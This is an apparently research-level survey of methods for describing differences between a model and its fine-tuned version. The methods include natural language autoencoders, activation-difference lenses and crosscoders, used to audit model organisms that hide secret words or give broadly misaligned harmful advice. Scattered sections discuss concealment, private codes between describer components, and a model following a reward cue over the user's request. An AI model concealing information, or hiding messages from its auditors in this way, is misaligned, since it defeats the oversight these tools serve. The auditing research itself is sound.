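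False alarms were rare except for two words. "Book" appeared for 40% of the differences from Qwen organisms with a different secret word, and "song" was also common. An auditor with only one fine-tuned model could not have known that "book" was a false alarm.

Positions that revealed the secret word tended not to reveal that the model was hiding something, and vice versa. Blasi Núñez and colleagues think this may be because the descriptions are short and the stronger concept crowds out the other.

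They then trained two of the NLAs further on differences, adding a bonus to the reconstruction reward whenever a description contained the right word. The training data consisted of six Taboo organisms and a larger set of word analogies. On seven organisms with new secret words, the share of Qwen descriptions that named the word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. Mentions of the other organisms' words mostly stayed below 2%, so the verbalizer hadn't just learned to list nouns. Gemma 3 12B improved only from 5.9% to 10.0%, mainly on words it had sometimes found before. Its Taboo training data came from a single position where the activation never varies between prompts, so it had much less to learn from.

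The outcome was sensitive to the size of the bonus. With a bonus half as large, Qwen's descriptions came to mention secrets and hints at almost every position, regardless of the input, and were no better at naming the word in the long run. Training a describer to find one kind of thing can therefore lead it to report that thing everywhere. The method also requires examples where the answer is a known word, but an auditor looking for an unknown change may not be looking for a word.

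### The Activation Difference Lens

Emergent misalignment is a broad trait, so matching words won't detect it. Blasi Núñez and colleagues instead used a grading procedure from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025). That paper also introduced the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), the main method they compared theirs against.

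ADL starts from 10,000 passages of text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions, the researchers subtract the original model's middle-layer activation from the fine-tuned model's and average over all the passages:

δ̄ = average of [h(fine-tuned) − h(original)]

Averaging mostly cancels out whatever depends on the particular passage and leaves what fine-tuning added to every text. It also shrinks a change that appears in only one passage in a thousand a thousandfold, so ADL is suited to constant changes but not rare ones.

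Two tools then turn this average into words. Patchscope inserts it into a prompt built from repeated words and records which words the model predicts next. For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "investments" and "high". Steering adds a multiple of the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary questions. When a model fine-tuned to express a love of cats was steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included a "cozy cat coffee". Both tools describe the average in the model's own vocabulary, without a trained verbalizer.

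Finally, an agent built on GPT-5 reads all this output and guesses what the fine-tuning was for, and a second language model grades the guess from 1 to 5. A 2 roughly means the guess has the general topic right. For the misaligned models, higher grades require recognising that the advice is bad and that the misalignment is general.

Across 33 model organisms, an agent that had the ADL output and could ask the models five questions scored at least 2 on 91% of them. An agent without the output scored at least 2 on 39%, even though it could ask 50 questions. The agent with the output scored at least 4 on 30%, compared with 1% for the agent without it.

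Minder, Slocum and colleagues also ran Patchscope on each model's average activations without subtracting anything. They highlight one case, a Gemma model with all its weights fine-tuned, in which the trace was so strong that relevant words still appeared. Normally the trace is readable only after subtraction, which is the clearest evidence for describing the difference between two models' activations instead of comparing separate descriptions of each.

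### Why the misaligned trait got lost

Blasi Núñez and colleagues ran this procedure on three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5 7B. They compared ADL with their NLA, an Activation Oracle they had trained for the purpose, and a black-box agent that could only question the models.

| What the fine-tuning data contained | ADL | Activation Oracle | NLA | Black-box agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
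| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Mean | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

All three methods that look inside the models beat the black-box agent, even though it could ask five questions and the agents reading the methods' output asked none. The ranking of the three methods is less certain because there were only three organisms. The NLA nearly matched ADL on medical advice and fell behind mainly on finance and sports.

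The NLA received lower grades because the agent reading its descriptions took whatever recurred most as the finding. The descriptions usually opened with a label for genre and format, such as "Blog-style article tone with actionable financial advice structure". Nearly every description included a label like this, while only some mentioned the topic of the fine-tuning, and only in passing. The agent would therefore conclude that the fine-tuning had been about blog posts, and it rarely mentioned the harmful advice in its guess.

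So the text contained at least part of the information, and the reader missed it. The genre labels are a pattern the NLA learned in training, much like the shared phrasing that raises the similarity of unrelated descriptions. The same remedy might help here, which is to have the NLA describe several unrelated fine-tuned models and disregard whatever it writes about all of them. Blasi Núñez and colleagues recommend comparisons of this kind, but such comparisons can't help when a description never mentions the topic.

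### Are the test models too easy to read?

Minder, Slocum and colleagues raise a serious objection to results like these, including their own. If every document in a model organism's training data concerns the same subject, the model can lower its prediction error by representing that subject regardless of the text. This leaves a trace that ordinary fine-tuning might not.

They tested the explanation on models that had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes. They replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference with the original model's values. Prediction error rose on the fine-tuning documents in all three models, and on ordinary text it fell in two of them. This is what one would expect if the trace were a form of overfitting. (In the third, Gemma 3 1B, replacing activations along almost any direction was disruptive, which muddied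 the result.)

Next they diluted the training data with ordinary documents. Even one for every ten documents about the false fact weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged above 2. Part of this drop occurred because the models, most noticeably Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the false facts less well.

ADL revealed less about broader fine-tuning. It showed no clear trace of the training's purpose when base models were compared with the chat assistants their developers had made from them. Vision-language models adapted to biomedical, food or satellite images had faint traces that sometimes let the agent identify the purpose.

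A third check compared organisms with the base model instead of the chat model, so the difference also included all of the chat training. The agent identified the false facts about as well as before. This means that the effects of a short, narrow course of fine-tuning dominated those of a much larger one, which is not how a realistic change would look.

The results held up better for the misaligned models than for the others. After ordinary chat data was mixed into the training, the harmful behaviour persisted and the trace weakened, but the ADL agent still did better than a black-box agent with 50 questions. So at least one safety-relevant change remains partly readable without the artificial concentration of training data.

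This also bears on the NLA results, because the Taboo and misaligned models that Blasi Núñez and colleagues used are light, narrow fine-tunes of the same kind. Qwen2.5-Coder, where the NLA failed outright, is at the other extreme. An auditor will more often face something in between, a model with months of varied training on top of the last version, and there is little evidence yet on how well differences can be described in that case.

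### Crosscoders

ADL finds the change by subtraction and then describes it in words. Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced, go further by splitting the change into separate features before the description step.

A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once. For each input it computes a single list of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on, and uses it to rebuild both activations. Each feature has its own direction in each model:

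original activation ≈ sum of fⱼ × dⱼ(original)

fine-tuned activation ≈ sum of fⱼ × dⱼ(fine-tuned)

If both models use a feature, its direction in each model will be long. If only the fine-tuned model uses it, its direction in the original model should shrink to zero. The researcher compares the two lengths, collects the features that appear to belong to only one model, and labels them from the texts that activate them most.

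Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three distinct groups: shared, base-only and fine-tuned-only. The last two groups had four to five thousand features each, most with no obvious meaning. A few thousand shared features pointed in quite different directions in the two models, perhaps because fine-tuning had put existing concepts to new uses.

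The grouping was partly an artifact. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found two ways in which a shared concept can be mistaken for a new one. The first, complete shrinkage, arises because the original crosscoder training penalises long directions. If a concept is present but weaker in the base model, training may minimise the loss by dropping its base direction entirely. In the second, latent decoupling, the crosscoder reconstructs the concept in the base model from other features. They found pairs of features, one apparently base-only and one apparently chat-only, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

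To detect both problems, they measured how much a supposedly chat-only feature helps to rebuild the base model's activations, compared with the chat model's. The ratio is near 0 if the feature is specific to the chat model and near 1 if it is equally present in both. When they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that the original method classified as chat-only failed this test. A feature's label can't reveal this error, because a label such as "Refuses harmful requests" can describe the feature accurately even if fine-tuning didn't introduce it.

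Replacing the penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest features in each batch of inputs largely solved the problem. The chat-only features that remained were easy to interpret. One responded to users stating false information, another to questions about the model's own feelings, and several to different reasons for refusing a request. About 40% were active mainly on the template tokens that separate the turns of a conversation. NLA descriptions revealed the secret words at similar positions.

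Even the improved crosscoder left a lot out. Minder and colleagues fed the base model's activations through the later layers of the chat model and measured how far the output was from the real chat model's. Adding what the crosscoder had learned about the chat model closed 78% of the gap over the first nine tokens of a response, but only 59% over whole responses. Labels describe only the crosscoder's features, so they don't cover the part of the activations that it failed to reconstruct. Over whole responses, that part was at least as informative as the part it captured.

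A crosscoder also can't distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an existing one that now responds to different inputs. The second case could be more common, since fine-tuning appears to reuse functions that neurons already had.

Small changes pose a further difficulty, for the reason that CKA overlooks them: they contribute little to the total variance, so a crosscoder with a limited number of active features spends them on what the models share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the features for differences and add a term to the training loss:

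extra loss = ‖Δ − (W(fine-tuned) − W(original)) z‖²

Δ is the difference between the two models' activations, z holds the strengths of the reserved features, and each W holds those features' directions in one model. The crosscoder now has to account for the difference itself, even when it is small compared with the activations.

Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten narrowly fine-tuned model organisms in the evaluation, while older crosscoder variants succeeded on between four and six. Success meant that a feature's top examples fitted the fine-tuning and that steering with the feature changed the model's behaviour accordingly. The tests were the same for every variant, so the improvement came from locating the change better, not from describing it better. When the method compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, every reserved feature was almost equally strong in both (between 0.492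 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal), so it doesn't seem to produce false differences.

Kassem and colleagues usually found two features in the misaligned organisms, one that produced harmful advice and one that controlled refusals. Steering the original model with the first feature made it give harmful advice too, which suggests that fine-tuning activated something already in the model. When a language model graded what could be inferred from the output, Delta-Crosscoder did about as well as ADL overall but worse on the model with a preference for cats. The earlier objection also applies to these organisms, since all of them had narrow training.

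Subtraction requires two models with the same axes, but a crosscoder doesn't, because each feature has a separate direction in each model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, using 100 million pairs of activations from matching tokens. The researchers worked from written explanations of the features, and used steering as a causal test only on those whose explanations suggested a difference in behaviour. A feature with a vague explanation therefore probably went untested.

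## Whether a description is true of the activation

Comparing descriptions tells us about two models only if the descriptions are accurate, and a description can be accurate in more than one way. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, give the example of an input that reads "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". An NLA for Qwen2.5 7B generated a description of the activation that first included "his actual full name is Kristopher Ellis", then gave the name as Tracy Ellzell, and also included the statement that the clause "requires a period or continuation".

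This description may well let a reader pick out the activation from many others, since few texts contrast a stage name with a real one. But it isn't true of the input, which contains neither name. It could still be right about the activation's role in the model. To find out, someone would have to change the activation and see whether the model stops predicting a full stop.

The role matters most when comparing models. Both models receive the same input, so descriptions that only report the input correctly will be the same for both. An auditor is looking for differences in what each model adds to the input and does with it.

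### Identifying without describing

Slava Chalnev found that descriptions from a system much like an NLA were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing (*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). Chalnev took this as a sign that the training loop worked, "not that the descriptions are good". Simple linear classifiers did better than the describer at classifying the same activations.

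Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld make the general argument in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The reconstruction test credits a description only for how close the rebuilt activation comes to the original.
2. To get close, a description only has to single out the right activation.
3. A description can single out an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.
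4. So a close reconstruction doesn't show that the description is right about what the activation does.

Their example is a description with two clauses. The first is that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first clause may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the second does not lower the score, and replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class changes the score only as much as the new words change the reconstruction.

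They contrast this with an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5, which had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers suppressed an internal "Texas" feature and put in one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Had "Texas" been the wrong label, the swap would probably have failed. A reconstruction score offers no such check. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas, but only the former hints at how the model got from Dallas to Austin. A reconstructor that recovered only what the two phrases share would score them equally. (Šekrst and Geld accept that a real activation contains more than Texas, so the two wouldn't score exactly the same.)

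I think the argument is right about what the score guarantees, but it doesn't show that descriptions are usually wrong about roles. Accurate descriptions may still tend to reconstruct better.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a tendency by deleting single claims from descriptions. Deleting a true claim raised the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, so truth has some effect. But deleting a false claim related to the text also raised the error more than deleting an unrelated one, as one would expect if only closeness mattered. Both trends were noisy, and all the claims were about the input, so the test doesn't cover roles.

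### Steering with an edited description

In the work on NLAs, descriptions are treated as hypotheses and checked by other means besides the reconstruction score. One check is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. At the end of that line, before the model had written any more, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor R:

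Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

They then added this difference to the model's activation h at that one token:

new activation = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the rhymes, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked about half the time, and some of the verses were garbled.

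A vector built from the word "mouse" might simply make the model more likely to write "mouse". The other experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, the user asked for an odd number, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description produced a vector that increased odd answers more than a random vector did, although the edit never mentioned odd numbers. However, the behaviour was fragile and apparently doesn't occur in the public version of the model.

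Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments show a causal link between the activation and the output. They object that the vector may work like an extra line in the prompt stating that even numbers are penalised, whatever the original activation represented. One test would be to build a vector in the same way from two sentences that someone wrote without seeing any description. If it steered equally well, the experiment would provide little evidence about the NLA.

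Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that SAE features largely support the descriptions' claims, though the claims are often more specific than the features. This is useful evidence about content, because an SAE is much simpler and less able to add information that isn't in the activation. It is weaker evidence about roles, because people usually label SAE features by the inputs that activate them.

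They advise reading descriptions for themes and trusting claims that recur. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, the input supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. Claims that also appeared at earlier tokens were more likely to be true. But a describer can also repeat a claim out of habit, so recurrence alone doesn't make a claim reliable.

### How often the claims are false

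Lek and colleagues measured usefulness and support separately. One judging model answered questions using only the description. Another split the description into claims and checked each against the input. The table gives their results for the four NLAs that Anthropic released.

| NLA | Claims the input contradicts or doesn't support | Accuracy on 12 classification tasks | Accuracy at choosing the real continuation from ten |
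|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

A reader can learn a lot from a description even when most of it is unsupported. The Jonn Hart description has the wrong names, but a reader could still guess from it that the text was about a performer's name.

A claim that the input doesn't support can still be true of the activation. If a Taboo organism is concealing the word "moon", a description that mentions the moon may be correct even though the input never does. Checking claims against the input would count that mention as an error, even though the concealed word is what an auditor wants to find.

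Training doesn't seem to reduce the rate of false claims. Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs for three models and combined the rate of unsupported claims and the number of writing defects into one index. The index rose with the FVE (correlations of 0.78 to 0.96). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly flat rate of false claims for their Claude NLAs, so the increase may depend on the model or the judge.

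The descriptions did become more specific to their inputs. To measure this, Lek and colleagues paired similar texts that have different answers to the same question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They divided the probability that a judge answered correctly after reading the text's own description by the probability after reading the other text's description. This ratio was typically between 1.8 and 3 after the warm start and later rose to between 3.3 and 11. Most of the rise came from the wrong description becoming more misleading, not from the right one becoming more helpful. This is encouraging for comparing models, because descriptions this specific could in principle reveal small differences.

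### Starting from false statements

A 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5 7B shows that the truth of a description is only loosely connected to how well it reconstructs the activation. Two researchers trained one NLA normally and another from a warm start on deliberately false statements that Claude had written about each text. They then had Claude judge the claims in descriptions of 1,000 new texts.

| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
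|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start almost caught up with the normal NLA in reconstruction, but 99.3% of its claims remained implausible. Meanwhile, the normal NLA's claims became less plausible.

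Training did remove useless text. In another run, every warm-start summary ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage, and this sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. It was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false statement that varies with the input can help the reconstructor, and when it does, training does not push the model to remove it.

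The false descriptions were still partly correct, which makes the result less surprising. Claude usually quoted the end of the text correctly even when told to make things up, and the trained NLA often did too. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of the summaries, which covers the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67, so much of the score may come from a few correct words at the end. The experiment also used a small model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as the original recipe.

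### Changing the reward or changing the model

Lek and colleagues propose a different reward, partly because ordinary reconstruction ignores some kinds of information altogether. In their Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the description together with a noisy copy of the activation:

noisy activation = a × activation + b × noise, with a² + b² = 1

The denoiser predicts what the noise was. The verbalizer gets a higher reward the more its description helps with this, summed over many noise levels. A description can therefore increase the reward by ruling out activations that the noisy copy leaves possible, even if it wouldn't improve a single best guess.

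| Model | Unsupported claims, ordinary NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy, ordinary NLA | Classification accuracy, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA mostly prevents the increase in unsupported claims during training. It doesn't reward truth directly, and well over half the claims are still unsupported. Scores for predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification fell slightly for Qwen and Apertus but rose for Gemma.

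In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) argues for changing the model under study instead. Dingeto replaced each of 1,517 specific claims from the released Qwen NLA's descriptions with a false alternative and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. It got worse for only about 2% of the claims. The 2% is a lower bound, because a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

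Dingeto also trained small NLAs on template texts whose content was known exactly. In all five standard runs, the two halves of the NLA developed a private code, meaning false wording that the reconstructor relied on. An independently trained reconstructor mostly didn't rely on this wording, but still relied on the true claims. Swapping the reconstructor is a better test for such codes than paraphrasing, because a code based on meaning could survive a paraphrase.

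Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, adds a second term to the target model's own training loss:

loss = language-modelling loss + w × error in reading chosen facts from the activation

A simple linear classifier reads those facts from the activation, so the model learns to keep them easy to find. With RECAP, 44% of the context words that a new verbalizer named on Pythia-160M, a small language model, were correct, compared with 6% without it. A separate classifier recovered the facts from the activation better than the verbalizer did, so it could also be used to check the verbalizer's claims.

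This only works for facts chosen in advance, and a fact can be easy to read without affecting what the model does. The readability also fades within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning unless the extra training continues. When comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, a fact could therefore drop out of the descriptions even if the model still knows it.

### When the describer supplies the facts

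Some of what a describer writes comes from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined two methods older than NLAs, Patchscopes and a decoder trained on the LatentQA data. They began with common benchmark questions, such as which currency a country uses. The decoder answered 64% correctly when given activations from Llama 3.1 8B, and so did the same Llama model when given only the input text. Good results on such questions therefore don't show that a describer is reading anything beyond the input.

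Next they fine-tuned models on biographies of invented people. The decoder gave the right country 72% of the time when a person's attributes matched the associations of their name, but 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the attributes. This means the decoder had mostly been guessing from names.

In the most telling test, they taught the invented facts to the describer and varied whether the target model had learned them too. These are averages over six attributes, such as favourite food:

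| Describer | Target model had learned the facts | Target model had not |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA decoder | 24% | 27% |
| Patchscopes | 35% | 37% |

Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so lucky guesses account for part of these scores. But the facts can't have come from a target model that had never been exposed to them. Anyone comparing the two target models through these descriptions would have concluded that both contained the same information.

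Newer describers convey some information that they couldn't have had without the activation. For example, the base models' verbalizers in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* named the Taboo organisms' secret words. What a describer adds on its own is therefore a source of error that should be measured, but it doesn't justify dismissing every description.

### Predicting what a model will do

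If descriptions capture an activation's role, they should help predict how the model would behave under slightly different conditions. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this with CHIVE, a system that finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edits the prompts to discover the cause.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a short function called randomNum. Its answer was that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the range is 2 to 11. The error came from the function's parameter names, "max" and "min". Renaming them to "a" and "b" reduced the error from 26 of 30 responses to 1.

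Karvonen and colleagues turned such findings into claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour, half of them true. Claude Opus 4.8 judged each claim from the transcript, with or without access to an NLA, an Activation Oracle or SAE features. Its score was the probability that it would rate a random true claim above a random false one. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the tools changed this score by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and settings, and no change was distinguishable from zero. Other predictor models gave similar results.

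The descriptions almost always mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they rarely said that one caused the other, so they were rarely wrong about causes. Among the claims whose edit did change the behaviour, the NLA's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6%.

NLA descriptions also have limited value as a source of hypotheses, because a model can often guess the same causes without them. Karvonen and colleagues took four case studies from the original NLA work, including one in which Claude answered an English prompt in Russian because of badly translated training data. They gave older Claude models only a description of each behaviour. At least 60% of the time, the models' first three guesses included the cause that the NLA had suggested.

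The negative result is limited because the test covers only behaviour that a clear change to the prompt can explain, and nobody knows how well a perfect tool would do. The same kinds of tools have helped auditors with narrowly fine-tuned models, where the trained trait shows up as a topic that doesn't belong in the input. Comparing texts should therefore work best when one model represents an extra topic, and worst when both models represent the same things but connect them differently. For example, if an update stopped Gemma from being misled by parameter names, descriptions from before and after the update might both mention the names and the range.

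### Testing the comparison on identical models

Comparing text descriptions can make identical representations look different, because two describers may write different things about the same activation. Suppose an activation encodes only that a text is about some university, and each describer independently picks one of twenty names at random. They will disagree 95% of the time. In an extreme case, the NLAs with true and false warm starts described the same model and had similar reconstruction scores, but made very different claims.

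Different representations can also get similar descriptions, because describers with the same biases fill in missing details in the same way. This happened with the describers that had learned the invented biographies.

An identity test measures the error of the first kind. The researcher runs the whole comparison on a model and an exact copy of it. If the two models in the real comparison have separate describers, the copy needs its own describer too, trained with a new random seed and new warm-start summaries. The similarities might look like this (the numbers are invented):

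| What the researcher compares | Average similarity of matched descriptions |
|---|---|
| Model A twice, with one describer | 0.90 |
| Model A twice, with two describers | 0.81 |
| Models A and B, each with its own describer | 0.80 |

Model B looks almost the same as A when compared with 0.81, the right baseline here, but quite different when compared with 0.90. This test is unnecessary for CKA, because two copies of a model automatically score 1.

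If both describers can read both models, as is often possible after light fine-tuning, the researcher can try all four combinations. Suppose these are the shares of descriptions that mention a test (also invented):

| | Activations from A | Activations from B |
|---|---|---|
| Describer trained on A | 4% | 9% |
| Describer trained on B | 31% | 36% |

If each model had its own describer, the gap between the models would be 32 percentage points (4% versus 36%). When either describer is used for both models, the gap is only 5 points, so the other 27 come from the describer.

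A describer that wrote the same sentence about every activation would pass the identity test perfectly, but its comparisons would be useless. The researcher also needs to know whether the comparison detects real differences, and model organisms with known traits can show this. Some of these model organisms should have been trained in a way that changed how the model connects two things, not just given an extra topic. Li and colleagues suggest testing a describer on inputs where it and the target model would answer differently. Inputs on which models A and B answer differently would be useful for the same reason.

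A baseline without activations is also easy to add. A language model can write descriptions in the same format from the input text alone, as Claude does for the warm start. If A's and B's descriptions resemble each other no more than they resemble the baseline descriptions, their agreement may come entirely from the shared input.

When a claim appears for only one of the models, the researcher can check it directly. Šekrst and Geld propose editing the claim and running both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, the researcher can use the difference between the two reconstructions as a steering vector and see whether the model behaves as the claim predicts. Also using an independently trained reconstructor would help rule out a private code. They also recommend publishing the error rate for claims checkable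 against the input, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims about the model's processing, which are harder to check.

Steering can confirm that an activation affects behaviour without establishing what it represents. An activation described as the model's belief that it is being tested might instead represent that the prompt looks artificial. Šekrst and Geld point out that both representations would respond in the same way to the same manipulations.

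## What a description leaves out

A description with no false claims can still omit the difference between two models. The difference may not fit in a few hundred words, or it may lie in a part of the activation that the describer fails to capture. Training may also not encourage the describer to mention it, or English may have no word for it.

### How much fits in 500 tokens

Suppose someone flips a coin to choose model A or model B, runs a prompt through the chosen model and passes the activation to a describer. Information theory limits how well a reader of the description can tell which model it was. The rule is called the data-processing inequality:

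I(model; description) ≤ I(model; activation)

Here I is the mutual information, the number of bits of information that one variable contains about another. The inequality holds when the description depends on the model only through the activation, as it does if both models share one describer. If two activations produce the same description, no embedding model or judge can tell them apart from the text. Linear CKA also discards almost all the information, since it outputs a single number, but it does so after comparing the activations, whereas the text route discards information before the comparison.

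A description's length sets a second limit. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, so 500 tokens carry at most about 8,300 bits. A describer could reach that figure only by using every sequence of tokens equally often, and nearly all of them are gibberish. By a common estimate, fluent English carries about one bit per letter, so at four letters per token, 500 tokens carry roughly 2,000 bits. Some of those bits reflect chance, because NLAs choose their words by random sampling.

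An activation's storage size overstates how much information a description can leave out. In Qwen2.5 7B, an activation has 3,584 numbers, which take up 57,344 bits at 16 bits each. But many of the numbers vary together, and their last digits usually make little difference to the output. The weights are fixed, so the activation depends only on the input. If "The central bank raised interest rates again" is seven tokens, its activations can't carry more than about 116 bits about the input, and a description that quoted the sentence would preserve all of that information.

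A fairer comparison asks how many bits it takes to rebuild an activation to a given accuracy. If the 3,584 numbers were independent, normally distributed and equally variable, the minimum would be

bits = (3,584 / 2) × log₂(1 / (1 − FVE))

An FVE of 0.75 would require 3,584 bits, and 2,000 bits would give at most 0.54. The released NLA for this model reaches about 0.75, which suggests that real activations are much more predictable than this calculation assumes.

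A description's capacity is rarely the main obstacle when comparing two models. Telling A from B takes only one bit, and the phrase "looks like a test" provides it if it appears only in descriptions of B. Quoting the input both models share doesn't help distinguish them, so a description can fill all 500 tokens with true statements and still be useless for the comparison. When space runs short, a researcher can sample several descriptions or describe more tokens.

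### The part that goes missing

An NLA with an FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained. In three of the four models that Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested, light fine-tuning changed activations on neutral prompts by an amount equal to only about 10% of the variance. The unexplained part is about three times as large as this change, so the NLA's description could leave out the change entirely.

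To see what this would look like, treat these averages as if they applied to a single activation. Let e be the original reconstruction error, with squared length 0.3, and Δ the change from fine-tuning, with squared length 0.1. If the description stays the same after fine-tuning, so does the reconstruction, and the new squared error is

‖e + Δ‖² = 0.3 + 0.1 + 2 e·Δ

If the change is unrelated to the old error, the last term is 0 and the FVE falls from 0.7 to 0.6. If the change cancels part of the old error, the FVE can stay at 0.7 or rise to about 0.95. A steady FVE therefore doesn't prove that the descriptions captured the change.

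An NLA could easily completely miss a change made by fine-tuning. It is trained on the original model's activations, and if these hardly vary along some direction, it gets almost no reward for describing that direction. Fine-tuning could then shift every activation along a direction the NLA never learned to describe.

If descriptions ignored the change from fine-tuning, and that change was unrelated to the old reconstruction errors, the FVE would fall by one unit for each unit of change. Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured a fall of 0.28 per unit for Llama 3.3 70B and at most 0.10 for the other three models. The reconstructions therefore seem to have followed much of the change, although fine-tuning may also have made some activations easier to reconstruct.

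Some of the missing 30% also comes from the reconstructor. A description may mention the moon, but the reconstructor may not move far enough in the corresponding direction, so the reconstruction lacks that variance even though the reader has the information. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that, in the Taboo organisms, enough information survived for verbalizers trained only on the base models to name the secret words. Describing the difference between two activations also helps preserve information.

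### What the reward ignores

Lek and colleagues show that an informative description can earn nothing even if the reconstructor is perfect. Their example has four equally likely activations, all of length 1:

(1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1)

The reconstructor must output one vector of length 1. Suppose it has no description and guesses (1, 0). The squared errors for the four activations are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which average 2, and any other guess gives the same average. The description "horizontal" rules out the last two activations. The guess (1, 0) matches one of the remaining two and is opposite to the other, so the errors are 0 and 4, and the average is still 2. The description therefore earns no reward, even though it halves the number of possibilities.

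In general, the lowest average error that any reconstructor can achieve with a description z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of the activations that lead to that description. In the example, this average is zero with or without the word "horizontal".

Something similar could happen with opinions if support for a policy and opposition to it point in opposite directions. The phrase "takes a strong position on immigration" rules out neutral texts, but the supporting and opposing activations would cancel in the average. An auditor might well want to know that a fine-tuned model had begun to take strong positions, but in this case training wouldn't reward the NLA for mentioning it.

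Flow-NLA avoids this problem by giving its reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation. A copy at (0.5, 0.5) is equally close to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the description "horizontal" rules out (0, 1). In this example, Flow-NLA's reward is about one bit higher for the informative description, which matches the amount of information the description contains.

It isn't clear how much this matters in practice. Flow-NLA did about as well as the ordinary NLA on the classification tasks, but those tasks cover properties such as topic, tense and language, which ordinary training may already capture. Neither version's descriptions can reflect a change in an activation's length, since both versions rescale activations.

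### Concepts without a word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines divide up the world differently, so understanding AI will require new words. Familiar words can mislead even when they seem to fit. OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a separate label, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. Familiar words can also mislead when comparing models, because two models can each have a feature labelled "sentiment" even if those features classify different texts as positive.

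Hewitt and colleagues accept that it may be possible to describe any concept at length in existing words, but they object that this would be cumbersome. Without the word "house", people would have to explain what they meant every time, and they couldn't form words like "houseboat".

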